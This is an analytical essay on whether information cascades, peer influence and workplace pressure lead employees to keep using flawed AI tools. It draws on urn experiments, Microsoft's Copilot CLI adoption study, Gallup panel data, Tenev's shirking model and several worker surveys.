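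These results are consistent with each other if earlier players sometimes made mistakes. A third player who sees two guesses of A and then draws a *b* should put the probability of urn A at 67% if both earlier players followed their own balls. When Alevy and colleagues factored in their estimates of how often players erred, that probability fell to 59% among students and 51% among traders, so a trader who followed his own ball was almost as likely to be right as one who followed the others. Traders were also more willing to join a cascade when even the least reliable of the earlier players had a good record, while students, if anything, did the reverse. Office workers could use similar judgement if they knew which colleagues check their AI output, but they can't learn this from a count of users.

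The harder version resembles AI use more closely. It adds four *a* balls to each urn, so that A holds six *a* and one *b*, and B holds five *a* and two *b*. Drawing an *a* is now only weak evidence for urn A, but drawing a *b* doubles the odds of urn B, much as noticing an error did for the odds that a tool was bad in the earlier example of repeated use.

With these urns, two *a* balls and one *b* favour urn B, even though there are more *a* balls. In cases like this, where counting the balls gives the wrong answer, only 44% of subjects' guesses were consistent with Bayes' rule, compared with 76% where counting gave the right answer. Of the subjects who had drawn a *b* themselves, 74% correctly guessed B, but only 31% of those who had drawn an *a* did, although the earlier guesses should have persuaded them. If AI users behave the same way, most who catch an error will act on it, and most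 who haven't caught one will discount other people's bad experiences.

### Consequences for premise 3

Premise 3 requires colleagues' example or adoption pressure to outweigh a person's own bad experience. To the extent that colleagues' choices matter only as evidence, the experiments suggest this is less likely than cascade theory implies.

The experiments also suggest that people's choices reveal more about their own evidence than the theory predicts. In the office model, workers who need odds of 1.6 to 1 or 2 to 1 before going against their own trial would follow that trial when the evidence is tied. In that case, the chance of a correct cascade was 84% instead of 75%.

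Bob's adoption is then stronger evidence for Carol, and after a bad trial of her own the odds are 2.3 to 1 in the tool's favour. At the thresholds in either analysis, she still follows the others. If workers were slightly more stubborn and required odds of 2.5 to 1 to go against their own trials, a cascade would need a lead of three adoptions or rejections instead of two, and the firm would be right 93% of the time.

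A minority of workers who rely on their own evidence could help reveal whether a tool is bad, even after a herd has formed. Suppose that 19% of a firm's 1,000 workers always act on their own trial of the tool and everyone else adopts it. About 133 people would refuse a bad tool and about 57 would refuse a good one, so anyone who could count the refusals could probably tell which kind the firm had bought.

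But seeing other people's choices is still a poor substitute for seeing their evidence. In the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, 606 subjects guessed an urn's main colour 20 times, receiving a new signal in each round that was 60% accurate. Those who could see other people's guesses did better than those who saw only their own signals. However, when people saw one another's guesses but not their signals, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. Larger groups did better only when everyone could also see all the signals, which supports premise 2.

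### What the urn leaves out

The standard experiment pays people only for being right. Hung and Plott, in *Information Cascades*, also studied an arrangement that rewarded conformity, but that is still different from a manager rewarding the use of one particular tool. An experiment without adoption pressure can't measure how many workers keep using a tool they distrust because they are rewarded for using it.

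**Unclear evidence.** In these experiments, a ball is either *a* or *b*, and the player knows how far to trust it. Someone who reads an odd sentence in an AI draft may not know whether it is wrong, or whether another tool would have done better. Agranov and colleagues found that people relied on others almost exclusively when their own evidence was weak, with the colours drawn so far close to balanced. People may therefore be much more likely to follow their colleagues when they only vaguely sense that a tool is unreliable than when they have seen a clear error.

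Laboratory subjects also usually find out whether they were right, while an office worker may never learn whether an AI summary was accurate. The traders learned which urn was the true one after every round. Between the first three rounds and the last three, their rate of joining wrong cascades fell from 13% to 2%, and their rate of joining correct ones rose from 24% to 46%.

Recent cascade research has started to include AI, though often not as a tool that people choose whether to adopt. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, analysed how people judge news stories that carry an AI credibility label. They found that the average user trusted the label less than her own impression but more than several other users' judgements. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) is about herding among AI agents. A more useful experiment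 for premise 3 would have people notice an error by an AI tool, see how many colleagues use it, and decide whether to keep using it.

Everyone in the urn experiment has to announce a guess, so a player who trusts her own ball over the majority puts her disagreement on record. At work, the employee who caught the invented policy can trust her own experience just as firmly and check every later draft more carefully without telling anyone, and still be counted as a satisfied user.

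## Imitation in the field, from music downloads to coding agents at Microsoft

Outside the laboratory, nobody records private signals, so an observer has to infer why colleagues take up the same tool one after another. They may have learned from one another, or their boss may have told them all to try it. They may also be alike, because people who do similar work tend to end up in the same team, which sociologists call homophily, and a tool that suits one of them will probably suit the others.

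Copying, similarity and instruction all produce the same rising count of users, but they affect the evidence about errors differently. People who adopt a tool because it suits their work are using their own judgement, so their choices still reveal what they know, whereas adoption on instruction reveals only the instruction. An information cascade requires people to copy one another, so a field study can't show that one exists unless it can distinguish copying from similarity and instruction.

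### Downloads with and without a crowd

Researchers can isolate copying if they control what people see. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned some visitors to see only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

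Because the worlds had the same songs and the same kind of visitors, neither homophily nor instruction could explain large differences between them. In all eight, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than among visitors who saw no counts. A song's success also varied more from world to world than between groups who chose independently. Both effects grew when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

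So people copy strangers even when they gain nothing by conforming and can easily judge for themselves. Salganik and colleagues called the result similar but not identical to an information cascade. One difference may be that the counts mainly steered people towards certain songs, which they then judged by ear. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the songs' true popularity for 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not fully hold.

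Software gives a closer parallel, though without the random assignment. Duan, Gu and Whinston (2009), in *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet*, found that downloads of a program jumped or dropped when its place in the download ranking changed. User reviews had no effect on the adoption of the most popular program, and mattered more the lower a program ranked. A review is a private signal that someone has taken the trouble to publish. If offices work the same way, reports of errors would have the least influence on new users of the tool that everyone already uses. (A less worrying explanation is that people already know a lot about the most popular program, so another review adds little.)

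Zhao, Tian and Xue (2020), in *Herding and Software Adoption*, found that among apps with the same number of downloads, those with a higher ranking lost more of their users after installation. The likely reason is that a high ranking attracts people whom the app doesn't suit, and they stop using it once they find out. Zhao and colleagues treat this as evidence of cascades. It may be, but it also suggests that those cascades ended once people had used the apps themselves. Premise 3 holds only if people keep using a tool after a bad experience, but these users stopped using the apps.

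### Failures that drop out of sight

Denrell (2003) explains in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that organisations learning from one another see too few failures, because they can observe only organisations that still exist. A risky practice that makes no difference to performance on average can then seem to improve it, because many of the organisations it ruined are no longer there to be counted.

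The same thing can happen inside a firm. Suppose 20 teams try an AI tool for writing client proposals. Ten save 10 hours a month, while the other ten lose 10 hours a month correcting its output, so on average the tool saves no time. The disappointed teams drop it. Even though nobody has lied or kept quiet, anyone who then asks the tool's current users about it will hear of ten successes and no failures.

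Whether this misleads the next team depends on how visible the failures are, and in shipping they were quite visible. Greve (2011), in *Fast and Expensive*, studied the spread of the high-speed ferry, which disappointed its buyers because it burned a lot of fuel and was expensive to maintain. Shipping firms imitated others that adopted the ferries, but became less likely to follow them once those others had started using the ferries or had abandoned them. Greve wrote for INSEAD Knowledge that firms with headquarters near earlier adopters were early to realise that the benefits were low. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Tell the Age of an Innovation* adds that news of costly technical problems leaked out and led operators to reconsider, although some concluded that fast ferries still made sense for them.

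Greve's result is encouraging because firms learned from their rivals' use as well as their adoption, even though the rivals had no reason to help. But abandoning an AI tool is less visible than putting a ferry up for sale, because a worker can stop using the tool without anyone noticing.

### Who tried Copilot CLI

The field study closest to the office model comes from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers during the rollout of two coding agents in early 2026. Both agents work in a command line, where programmers type instructions as text, and they carry out commands there partly on their own.

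The analysis of adoption covers only one of the two agents, Copilot CLI, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The researchers started with every employee who had a software engineering job title, then removed anyone who had ever had access to the rival agent, Claude Code, or had used Copilot CLI before 5 January 2026. Everyone left could have tried Copilot CLI but had not yet done so. Earlier studies that identified AI users by traces in public code had no such list, so they could not tell a non-user from a user who left no trace.

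Usage logs recorded when each engineer used the tool, up to 29 April. For every engineer and week, the researchers calculated how much that person's colleagues had used it in the previous 14 days, and they measured this separately for different colleagues:

- **Reviewer peers** had exchanged at least three code reviews with the engineer in the 13 weeks before the rollout.
- **Skip-level peers** reported up to the same manager's manager.
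- **The direct manager** either had or had not used the tool.

A statistical model then predicted whether an engineer who had never used the tool would open it that week:

log odds of first use = week effect + division effect + engineer's background + colleagues' recent use

The week effect removes anything that affected the whole company at once, such as a holiday, and the division effect removes lasting differences between large parts of the company, such as those due to an enthusiastic division head. Background means career stage, years at Microsoft, recent coding activity and earlier use of Copilot inside a code editor. A second model used the same information to predict whether engineers who had tried the tool kept it, meaning they used it on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with their first day of use.

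| Colleagues who had used the tool, compared with none | Change in odds of trying it | Change in odds of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter or more of reviewer peers | +54% | similar |
| More than a quarter of skip-level peers | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager | +82% | +22% |

These are changes in odds, which sound larger than changes in probability. Suppose an engineer with no skip-level peers on the tool had a 2% chance of trying it in any given week. Odds 216% higher would make that chance about 6%. Over 16 weeks, if nothing else changed, the chance of having tried the tool would rise from 28% to 63%, which is still a large difference. If half of the adopters without such peers kept the tool, odds 66% higher would mean that 62% of those with many such peers did. (The 2% and the half are invented.)

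Engineers who had used Copilot in their code editor on more than 60 days had 83% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had never used it there. But engineers with any such experience had 12% to 15% lower odds of keeping the new tool, perhaps because they had a familiar one to go back to. The busiest programmers had higher odds of both trying and keeping it. Seniority made a modest difference to who tried it, and years at the company made hardly any.

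### Influence, similarity or an email from above

Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate peer influence from homophily. They also note that working for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and encourages their use, may have shaped their questions and interpretation.

Skip-level peers' use was the strongest predictor in the table of an engineer's own use, but it is also the hardest to interpret as learning. These peers probably include people she has never worked with, while her reviewer peers read her code and discuss it with her. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) suggests that engineers see adoption as a sign of what the wider organisation values. But a manager two levels up may also have recommended the tool to everybody, or the whole group may work on code that the agent handles well. The division effects would not account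 for either explanation if it applied to only one group within a division.

The comparison between the two kinds of peer is not quite fair, though. An engineer with three reviewer peers reaches the top category as soon as one of them opens the tool, but an engineer with 40 skip-level peers reaches it only when about ten have. One curious reviewer is much weaker evidence than ten users that either enthusiasm or an instruction has spread.

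In usage logs, following an instruction can look like imitating colleagues. Soon after the study period ended, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw Claude Code from most engineers and told them to move to Copilot CLI. In the logs, those engineers would have looked as if they had chosen Copilot CLI themselves, a few weeks after their colleagues did. The researchers ended their analysis before the announcement for this reason. Smaller instructions during the study, such as a team leader's request in a meeting, would not have appeared in the data.

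An earlier experiment, also led by Microsoft researchers, found much less sign of peer effects. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, half of whom were randomly given access to an assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. Among those who got it, the share of a worker's colleagues with a licence explained almost none of the variation in use. Even the larger estimate implied that raising that share from zero to the median of 12% would increase the share of weeks in which a person used the tool by only 0.65 percentage points. A worker's firm alone explained about a quarter of the variation. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and the researchers suspected that training or management practices they couldn't observe explained the differences between firms.

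The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dillon and colleagues counted coworkers who had a licence, whether or not they used it, and the median worker had just one such coworker. Over 90% of the workers with access tried the assistant at least once, so use differed mostly in how often people came back to it. At Microsoft, too, colleagues' use predicted keeping the tool less strongly than trying it. Still, the large differences between firms are a reason to suspect that some of what looks like peer influence within a company comes from its management.

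### Trying a tool and keeping it

The drop from 216% to 66% is consistent with people following their colleagues at first and relying on their own experience later. Daniel Russo, a software engineering researcher quoted by LeadDev, puts it this way: "Trying is social; staying is about fit." If that is right, herding most affects the decision to try a tool, when people have the least experience of it to suppress.

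The drop is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because people who try a tool without any encouragement are unusual. Suppose two groups of 100 engineers each have 20 who are keen on new tools and 80 who are lukewarm. Of those who try the tool, 80% of the keen engineers and 40% of the lukewarm ones keep it. In the group where nobody else uses it, only the keen engineers try it, and 80% of them keep it. In the group where many colleagues use it, everyone tries it and 48% keep it. Engineers who try the tool would then be less likely to keep it if their colleagues use it, even though it works equally well in both groups and nobody has changed how they weigh their own experience against their colleagues' example.

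This kind of selection probably lowered the 66% figure, so colleagues' true influence on whether people keep using the tool could be larger than it appears. It could also be smaller, because the groups where many people use a tool may well be the ones whose work it suits. Colleagues can also help one another get better results, which would be a good reason to keep using the tool.

The study also does not show how these engineers responded to errors. The logs counted days of use but did not record how often the agent was wrong, whether the engineer noticed or whether anyone reported it. The two-week window is also short. In the earlier example of repeated use, a worker with an accurate tally needed about seven weeks to outweigh what two colleagues' adoptions implied. Engineers who give an agent dozens of tasks a day would learn faster, but many of those counted as keeping the tool might have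 given it up in week five.

The study includes one example of someone who encountered errors and kept using a coding agent. The researchers also surveyed people who had attended an internal event about coding agents, and received 609 responses. A senior developer wrote that a coding task often took 5 to 10 prompts to clarify what was wanted and several more to point out errors, with each round lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The developer still found this useful because the waiting time was free for reviewing other people's work or attending meetings. This person had plenty of private signals of the agent's errors, and a sensible reason to continue that had nothing to do with colleagues.

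Many engineers may have stayed for similar reasons. The researchers estimate that people who adopted either agent merged 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) than they would have otherwise. They leave open whether the additional code was good, and acknowledge that their measure could miss problems such as added complexity. But a tool that helps people finish more work can be worth keeping even if it often makes mistakes, so continued use is poor evidence that someone has ignored a bad experience.

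A company with logs this detailed could test premise 3 much more directly. It could identify engineers who had to undo or rewrite a lot of the agent's work in their first weeks, and check whether those with many colleagues using the tool kept using it longer than those with few. To control for homophily, it could randomize which groups get access first.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues instead conclude that firms rolling out the tools should make engineers' use of them visible. Making use more visible without doing the same for errors would strengthen premise 2. Cat Hicks, a psychologist interviewed by LeadDev, advises leaders to make failures visible as well as successes. She also warns that, in the short term, adoption figures are the same whether a team is excited about a tool or afraid not to use it.

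### What managers add

A manager who uses a tool can teach by example, but also signals what gets approval. The 82% increase in the odds of trying Copilot CLI could reflect either, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention explicit and implicit directives as a possibility. Both would have much the same effect on how adoption aggregates people's judgements. If eight people adopt a tool because their manager did, the nine adoptions reflect one person's judgement. This resembles the version of the office model in which Ann was slightly better informed and the whole firm was right only as often as she was.

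Surveys suggest managers influence AI use well beyond software. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed a panel of more than 30,000 US employees surveyed between 2023 and early 2026 by Gallup, the polling company where he works. The share who used AI at least a few times a week rose from under 10% to 27%. By the end of 2025, this share had reached the low 40s, in per cent, among senior leaders and the low 20s among employees without management duties. Workers who said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users than similar workers who did not say this.

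That is a very large difference, but the company's plan may not have caused all of it. Someone who uses AI every day is more likely to have noticed the plan, and a firm whose work suits AI is more likely to have one. Makridis calls these estimates descriptive. He also had no data on whether each worker's own manager used AI, so his results concern direction from above more than imitation of a boss. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites a similar finding by Humlum and Vestergaard, that employers' encouragement, including providing and promoting tools, substantially raised both adoption and how much people used AI.

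The Gallup data are more informative about what happens after adoption, because the survey returned to many of the same people.

| Use in one survey | Frequent in the next | Occasional in the next | Little or none in the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| Occasional | 28% | 55% | 18% |
| Little or none | 8% | 16% | 75% |

"Little or none" means once a year at most, and occasional users include people who use AI a few times a year, so some of the movement between the two groups probably comes from people remembering their use differently. Even so, a fair number of workers gave up AI or cut back on it while use around them was growing quickly, which would not happen in a herd that nobody could leave. The survey did not ask these workers whether errors were the reason, and their colleagues may not have known that they had stopped.

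Most of the growth after 2024 came from occasional users who became frequent ones. These people had already tried AI, so copying others' decision to try it can't explain why they used it more. Better tools, growing skill and bosses' expectations, including usage targets, could.

### Firms that copy firms

Firms can also imitate each other when deciding whether to invest in a tool, before any worker uses it. Ameye, Bughin and van Zeebroeck (2023) found that use of AI spread from firm to firm somewhat like an epidemic. Their research predates much of the current use of generative AI at work. Firms that did not know what to use AI for were less inclined to follow the herd, while firms that were unsure how well a known use would pay off were more likely to follow it. Cascade theory would predict the second result, since a firm that can't judge the returns has more to learn from other firms' choices.

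A recent experiment provides stronger evidence that firms react to one another's adoption. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders?*, surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries in late 2025. Most underestimated the share of similar firms that had invested in AI, by an average of 14 percentage points for firms in their own country. The researchers gave a random half of the sample the correct figures. Those firms then planned to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3% among the rest. Random assignment rules out homophily as the cause of this difference, and nobody told the firms what to do.

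News that rivals were investing could have influenced firms either by suggesting that AI was worth more than they had thought (learning) or by making them more afraid of falling behind (competition). The effect came from beliefs about firms in the same country and was stronger in less concentrated markets, which Baumann and colleagues regard as suggestive evidence for competition. If they are right, many firms would invest in AI even if they learned nothing about its quality from their rivals' choices. However, the experiment measured plans rather than actual investment, and a similar one produced a different result. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) told firms in a Bank of Italy survey the true adoption rates among their competitors. This increased plans to adopt robots but had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI.

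Investors may also reward imitation. In *Herding Toward AI*, Godoy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that firms that followed their competitors in acquiring AI skills attracted about $630,000 more in capital, if they could absorb the new knowledge.

Workers can easily misread a decision made in this way. An employee whose own trial of a tool goes badly may assume that the company tested it thoroughly before paying for it, and trust that supposed test over her own experience. If the company bought the tool mainly because its competitors had, the test may never have happened. Firms in these experiments could not have learned of problems from the figures they received either, because those figures showed how many competitors had adopted AI but not how many were disappointed.

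## Pressure to adopt: pay, reputation and safety in numbers

A worker can follow her colleagues in adopting an AI tool without believing the tool is good. In an information cascade, she copies them because their choices persuade her that it probably is. A worker who conforms thinks the tool is bad but uses it anyway, because she would lose money or approval if she refused. User counts don't distinguish the two, but the conforming worker still trusts her own evidence and might share it if she felt safe.

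Researchers have names for several versions of this. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described *reputational herding* in 1990, with investment managers in mind. If able managers tend to reach the same conclusion while poor ones guess, employers will take agreement as a sign of ability. A manager who loses money looks unlucky rather than incompetent if everyone else loses it too, so copying the others protects her career even when she thinks they are wrong. *Preference falsification*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means misrepresenting in public what one wants because of social pressure. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group privately reject something, but each mistakenly believes that the others accept it.

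Suppose Carol, who adopted the tool in the office model despite a bad trial, is still using it a few weeks later to summarise client accounts. One of the summaries contained a made-up figure. When her manager asks what she thinks of the tool, she says it's great.

| Explanation | What Carol privately thinks | What might get her to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | The tool is probably good, because her colleagues chose it | Credible evidence that it is bad |
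| Reputational herding | It is probably bad, but failing alone would look worse than failing with everyone else | Respected colleagues dropping it |
| Preference falsification | It is bad, and she can't afford to say so | A safe way to say so |
| Pluralistic ignorance | It is bad, but her colleagues seem to like it | Learning that most of them don't |

An anonymous poll could separate most of these explanations by asking workers whether the tool is good enough for client work and how many of their colleagues they think would say yes. If most people with bad experiences still call the tool good, they may be in a cascade, or the tool may be useful despite its errors. If most call it bad but guess that their colleagues like it, that is pluralistic ignorance. If most call it bad and know that others agree, they keep using it for some reason other than belief. The explanations can overlap. When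 many people falsify their preferences, each sees only the others' public approval, which easily produces pluralistic ignorance.

### How a penalty protects a herd

After her bad trial, Carol thought the tool was 57% likely to be good. If she gains 1 from using a good tool, loses 1 from using a bad one and gets 0 from not using it, her expected gain from using it is 0.13. If a colleague then publishes a credible account of another bad trial, her estimate falls to 36% and she expects to lose 0.28 by using the tool, so she stops.

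Suppose the firm also cuts the bonus of anyone who doesn't use the tool, which costs them 0.5. Carol will stop only if she expects to lose more than 0.5 by using it, which means she must think it less than 25% likely to be good. At 36%, she keeps using a tool she believes is probably bad. A second published report would lower her estimate to 19%, and she would stop using it. But if the penalty were greater than 1, no evidence about the tool would make her stop, because she would lose more by refusing it than by using a tool she knew to be bad.

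Even a small penalty may be enough to stop a worker from refusing a faulty tool, because she bears the whole penalty while employers and clients bear much of the loss from the tool's faults. Publishing the tool's errors could still help by persuading the people who set the penalties. If the cause is pluralistic ignorance, publishing the poll might be enough, even if it described no errors.

### Too many to fire

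Rewards can keep a flawed tool in use even where nobody penalises workers for refusing it. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (Tenev, 2025) models a manager who wants workers to vet a new tool before using it but can't see whether they do. Tenev applies the model to generative AI and the 2008 financial crisis.

1. The manager commits to a rule for how many workers she will fire if their work fails.
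2. A new tool arrives that is useful to a share *h* of the staff, and everyone knows how large that share is. The tool is good with probability π. A good tool raises a worker's output from 1 to 1 + *g*, while a bad one reduces it to 0.
3. Each worker with access decides whether to vet the tool, which takes effort. The result is wrong with probability ε.
4. Each of them then decides whether to use it. The manager sees who uses the tool and pays them a premium immediately, before anyone knows whether their work has succeeded.
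5. The results arrive. If the tool was bad, the manager fires some of the workers whose work failed and pays to replace them.

Replacing a few people is cheap because suitable candidates live nearby. Replacing many may require relocation or retraining, so the total cost rises faster than the number of people replaced.

In an invented example, let π = 0.9, *g* = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. A worker who uses the tool without vetting it produces 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 on average. If she vets it and acts on the result, she produces 1.395. Vetting cuts her chance of failure from 10% to 1%, though it also makes her reject a good tool 9% of the time. The firm's net gain from vetting is 0.045 per user.

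A worker who vets the tool spends effort and sometimes forgoes the premium for using it. Suppose the effort is worth 0.027, the premium is 0.1 and keeping her job is worth 1. Vetting leads her not to use the tool 18% of the time, so she loses an average of 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 in premiums, for a total loss of 0.045. In return, vetting saves her from failure 9% of the time. This is worthwhile only if the manager fires at least half of those who fail, since 0.09 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.045.

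The manager must therefore decide whether she can afford to threaten half of them. Say that replacing a share *x* of the staff costs 30*x*². Even when everyone vets, a bad tool slips through 1% of the time, and she then has to carry out her threat. The threat is worth making if:

gain from vetting ≥ expected cost of replacing staff

0.045*h* ≥ 0.01 × 30 × (0.5*h*)² = 0.075*h*²

This holds as long as *h* is no more than 0.6.

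| Share of staff who can use the tool | Gain from vetting | Expected cost of the threat | Does the manager make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.009 | 0.003 | Yes |
| 40% | 0.018 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 60% | 0.027 | 0.027 | Indifferent |
| 80% | 0.036 | 0.048 | No |

Once more than 60% of staff have the tool, the manager does better to let failures go unpunished. The workers know this, so nobody vets the tool, and the chance that all its users fail at once rises from 1% to 10%. Expected output falls by about 2% at this threshold, even though more people can use the tool. Tenev regards this drop as the main result. In this example, output recovers by the time 68% of staff have the tool, so the lasting harm is the greater risk that all users fail at once.

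Suppose one worker learns for certain that the tool is bad. If 40% of staff have adopted it, using it would earn her 0.1 but give her a 50% chance of losing a job worth 1, so she refuses. If 80% have adopted it, she still earns the 0.1 and nobody will fire her, so she uses it. She trusts her private signal completely in both cases, so this is not an information cascade.

Tenev's historical example is the Gaussian copula, a formula banks used to price mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. Drawing on 95 interviews with people in finance, Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears found "pervasive dissatisfaction" with such models as early as 2006. But the standard formula made it easier for traders to claim a bonus that year based on a deal's full expected profit. Traders who wanted to use something else struggled to convince risk controllers that their positions were safe. Some people in finance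 evidently voiced their doubts, at least to interviewers, but the industry kept using the formula.

### What the model leaves out

Tenev's paper contains no data on how people use AI. In its model, workers either fail completely or not at all, whereas most AI errors at work are small and affect one document at a time. A manager can reprimand one careless employee without replacing half a department. The model therefore fits a hidden flaw that affects everyone at once better than an AI that occasionally invents a policy.

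The threshold also depends on the assumption that all users of a bad tool fail together even after vetting it, as if they had all run the same faulty test. If their tests went wrong independently, only about one careful user in ten would fail. With the numbers above, the manager could then carry out her threat even if every worker had the tool, at least while most of them were vetting it.

Workers in the model cannot report a flaw, so the model explains why people might keep using a bad tool but not why they would keep quiet about it. Tenev notes that the problem would disappear if one worker vetted the tool and shared the result before the others chose. Sharing the result once everyone is using the tool may be too late. A worker who reported the flaw then might also end the premium for herself and her colleagues.

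In the basic model, managers can punish workers only by firing them, but real managers have other ways to do so. If managers paid workers for what they produced, workers would have a reason to vet the tool no matter how many colleagues used it. This works only if the results are known before workers are paid. If they aren't, Tenev suggests that firms could reclaim bonuses later.

Another of Tenev's remedies is to announce in advance who will take the blame, such as the most senior person in any group that fails. Tenev compares this to a traffic officer who always stops the first car in a group of speeding drivers. The first driver slows down, which puts the next one in front, and eventually nobody speeds. Applied to AI tools, though, the rule would give senior staff a strong reason to hide any failure they could.

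### How many workers feel pressure

Most figures on adoption pressure come from companies with something to sell. GoTo, which published *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026), makes communications and IT-support software. Visier, whose survey McEachran (2026) describes in *Faking it*, sells workforce analytics. WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026) promotes software that helps employees use other software. Howdy.com, which published *AI Productivity Statistics*, supplies US firms with staff trained in AI. Its survey is the oldest of the four.

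| Survey | Respondents | Pressure or expectation | Pretence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoTo, November 2025 to January 2026 | 1,250 full-time knowledge workers in ten countries | 60% feel pressured to use AI to boost their productivity | – |
| Visier, in McEachran, September 2026 | 1,000 US workers | 45% feel under pressure to use AI tools | 48% have exaggerated their AI use or expertise |
| WalkMe, June 2026 | 2,037 US adults who use AI at work | 51% say that, because of AI, their manager or team now expects them to get more done in the same time | 33% have pretended to be more skilled with AI than they are |
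| Howdy.com, June 2025 | 1,047 full-time workers who use AI | 22% feel pressured to use AI in situations where they aren't comfortable with it | 16% sometimes pretend to use AI |

The surveys measure different things, which probably explains much of the gap between 22% and 60%. Howdy.com's figure covers AI use that makes people uncomfortable, so it is the closest to measuring pressure that overrides a worker's own judgement. WalkMe's figure covers expected output, which some workers could deliver without AI. Entry-level and early-career staff, who have the least standing to object, feel the most pressure, with 45% reporting it in SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026).

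None of these figures shows that pressure makes people ignore errors. In GoTo's survey, which comes closest, 43% said they had used AI content despite suspecting it was poor or contained errors, and 42% said they would rather risk making mistakes with AI than seem "slow" or "replaceable". That is roughly what premise 3 describes, but suspecting an error falls short of catching one, and people also pass on doubtful work because they are tired or in a hurry.

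Other answers in the same survey fit Tenev's model badly. Workers in the model feel safe because the firm can't fire them all, yet 83% of GoTo's respondents worried that they could be blamed or even dismissed for an AI mistake that hurt their company, and 31% had hesitated to use AI for fear of being blamed for its errors. If these fears are realistic, workers have a reason to check AI output no matter how many colleagues use the same tool, but also a reason to hide the errors they find.

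Concern for reputation can push workers toward AI or away from it. *Over 50% of workers say AI makes them look more experienced* (Mealha, 2026) describes a survey of 9,684 workers by Use.AI, which sells access to AI models. More than half said that AI made them look more experienced than they were. But visible use carries a stigma. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which employees earned supervisors' trust 68% of the time without AI and 24% with it. Someone who wants to look competent might therefore use AI and hide it.

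### Pretended use

When people pretend to use a tool, the herd looks larger than it is. Suppose that in the office model, three in ten people whose trial went badly claim to have adopted the tool anyway. Ann's apparent adoption should then favour the tool by odds of only about 1.5 to 1, instead of 2.3 to 1. Colleagues who know how common pretence is can allow for it, but those who take such claims at face value will overrate the tool, and some will adopt it because a colleague pretended to.

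In HCAMag's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*, Harvard Business School professors Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang use the term "symbolic adoption" for employees agreeing in meetings and then avoiding the tool. Narayandas saw the same thing with early sales software, when salespeople refused to enter their data for fear of revealing how they won deals. Symbolic adoption is preference falsification, but errors in the AI tool need not be the cause. The professors think people mainly fear losing the parts of their job that make them valuable.

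Hale (2026) reported in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees also lie about how much AI has helped them. These lies could mislead colleagues more than false claims of use, because they look like evidence of the tool's quality.

Workers may be pretending less about their AI skills. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, 45.2% of workers admitted to having pretended to know about AI in a meeting, compared with 28.3% a year later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, suggests that many now sincerely believe they are skilled, since 90% feel confident with AI although only about a quarter say that it works on the first try. If so, making it safer to speak up would do little for them, because they are already saying what they think.

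The little survey evidence available on pluralistic ignorance suggests against it. *The AI Skills Bubble* (Akhavan, 2026) reports that 63% of 1,500 US workers surveyed by the background-check company GCheck admitted exaggerating their AI skills. The Miami Herald adds that 70% believed everyone around them was exaggerating too, so they weren't taking their colleagues' claims at face value. They may still misjudge what their colleagues think of the tools, which the poll in Carol's office would measure.

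### When firms count use

In GoTo's survey, 47% of respondents said that performance reviews took account of their AI use, for example how well or how often they used it. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, December 2026) also reported bosses saying that AI had become an appraisal issue. A review that counts how often employees use AI gives them no credit for catching its mistakes, though a review of how well they use it can.

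Some firms treat the amount of AI activity as a measure of work. The newsletter HR Insights Today describes "tokenmaxxing", in which the number of tokens an employee uses becomes a proxy for productivity. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A target or leaderboard based on token counts can reward workers when their tools fail. If a tool invents a figure in a client summary and the worker needs four more requests to correct it, she uses more tokens and ranks above a colleague whose summary was correct on the first request.

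This could happen fairly often. In WalkMe's survey, 50.2% of workers said they had spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. A dashboard would record that time as heavy use, so these bad experiences would raise the usage figure. The workers would know that AI had slowed them down, but a manager might read the higher figure as enthusiasm.

Tracking employees' AI use may also encourage them to exaggerate it. McEachran reports findings from Andrea Derler, Visier's principal of research, that employees were more likely to exaggerate if their employer had set mandates or if they felt judged on how they engaged with AI. This correlation is what we would expect from preference falsification, but it doesn't establish that mandates cause exaggeration, because firms may set them where staff are already reluctant.

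### Most use is voluntary

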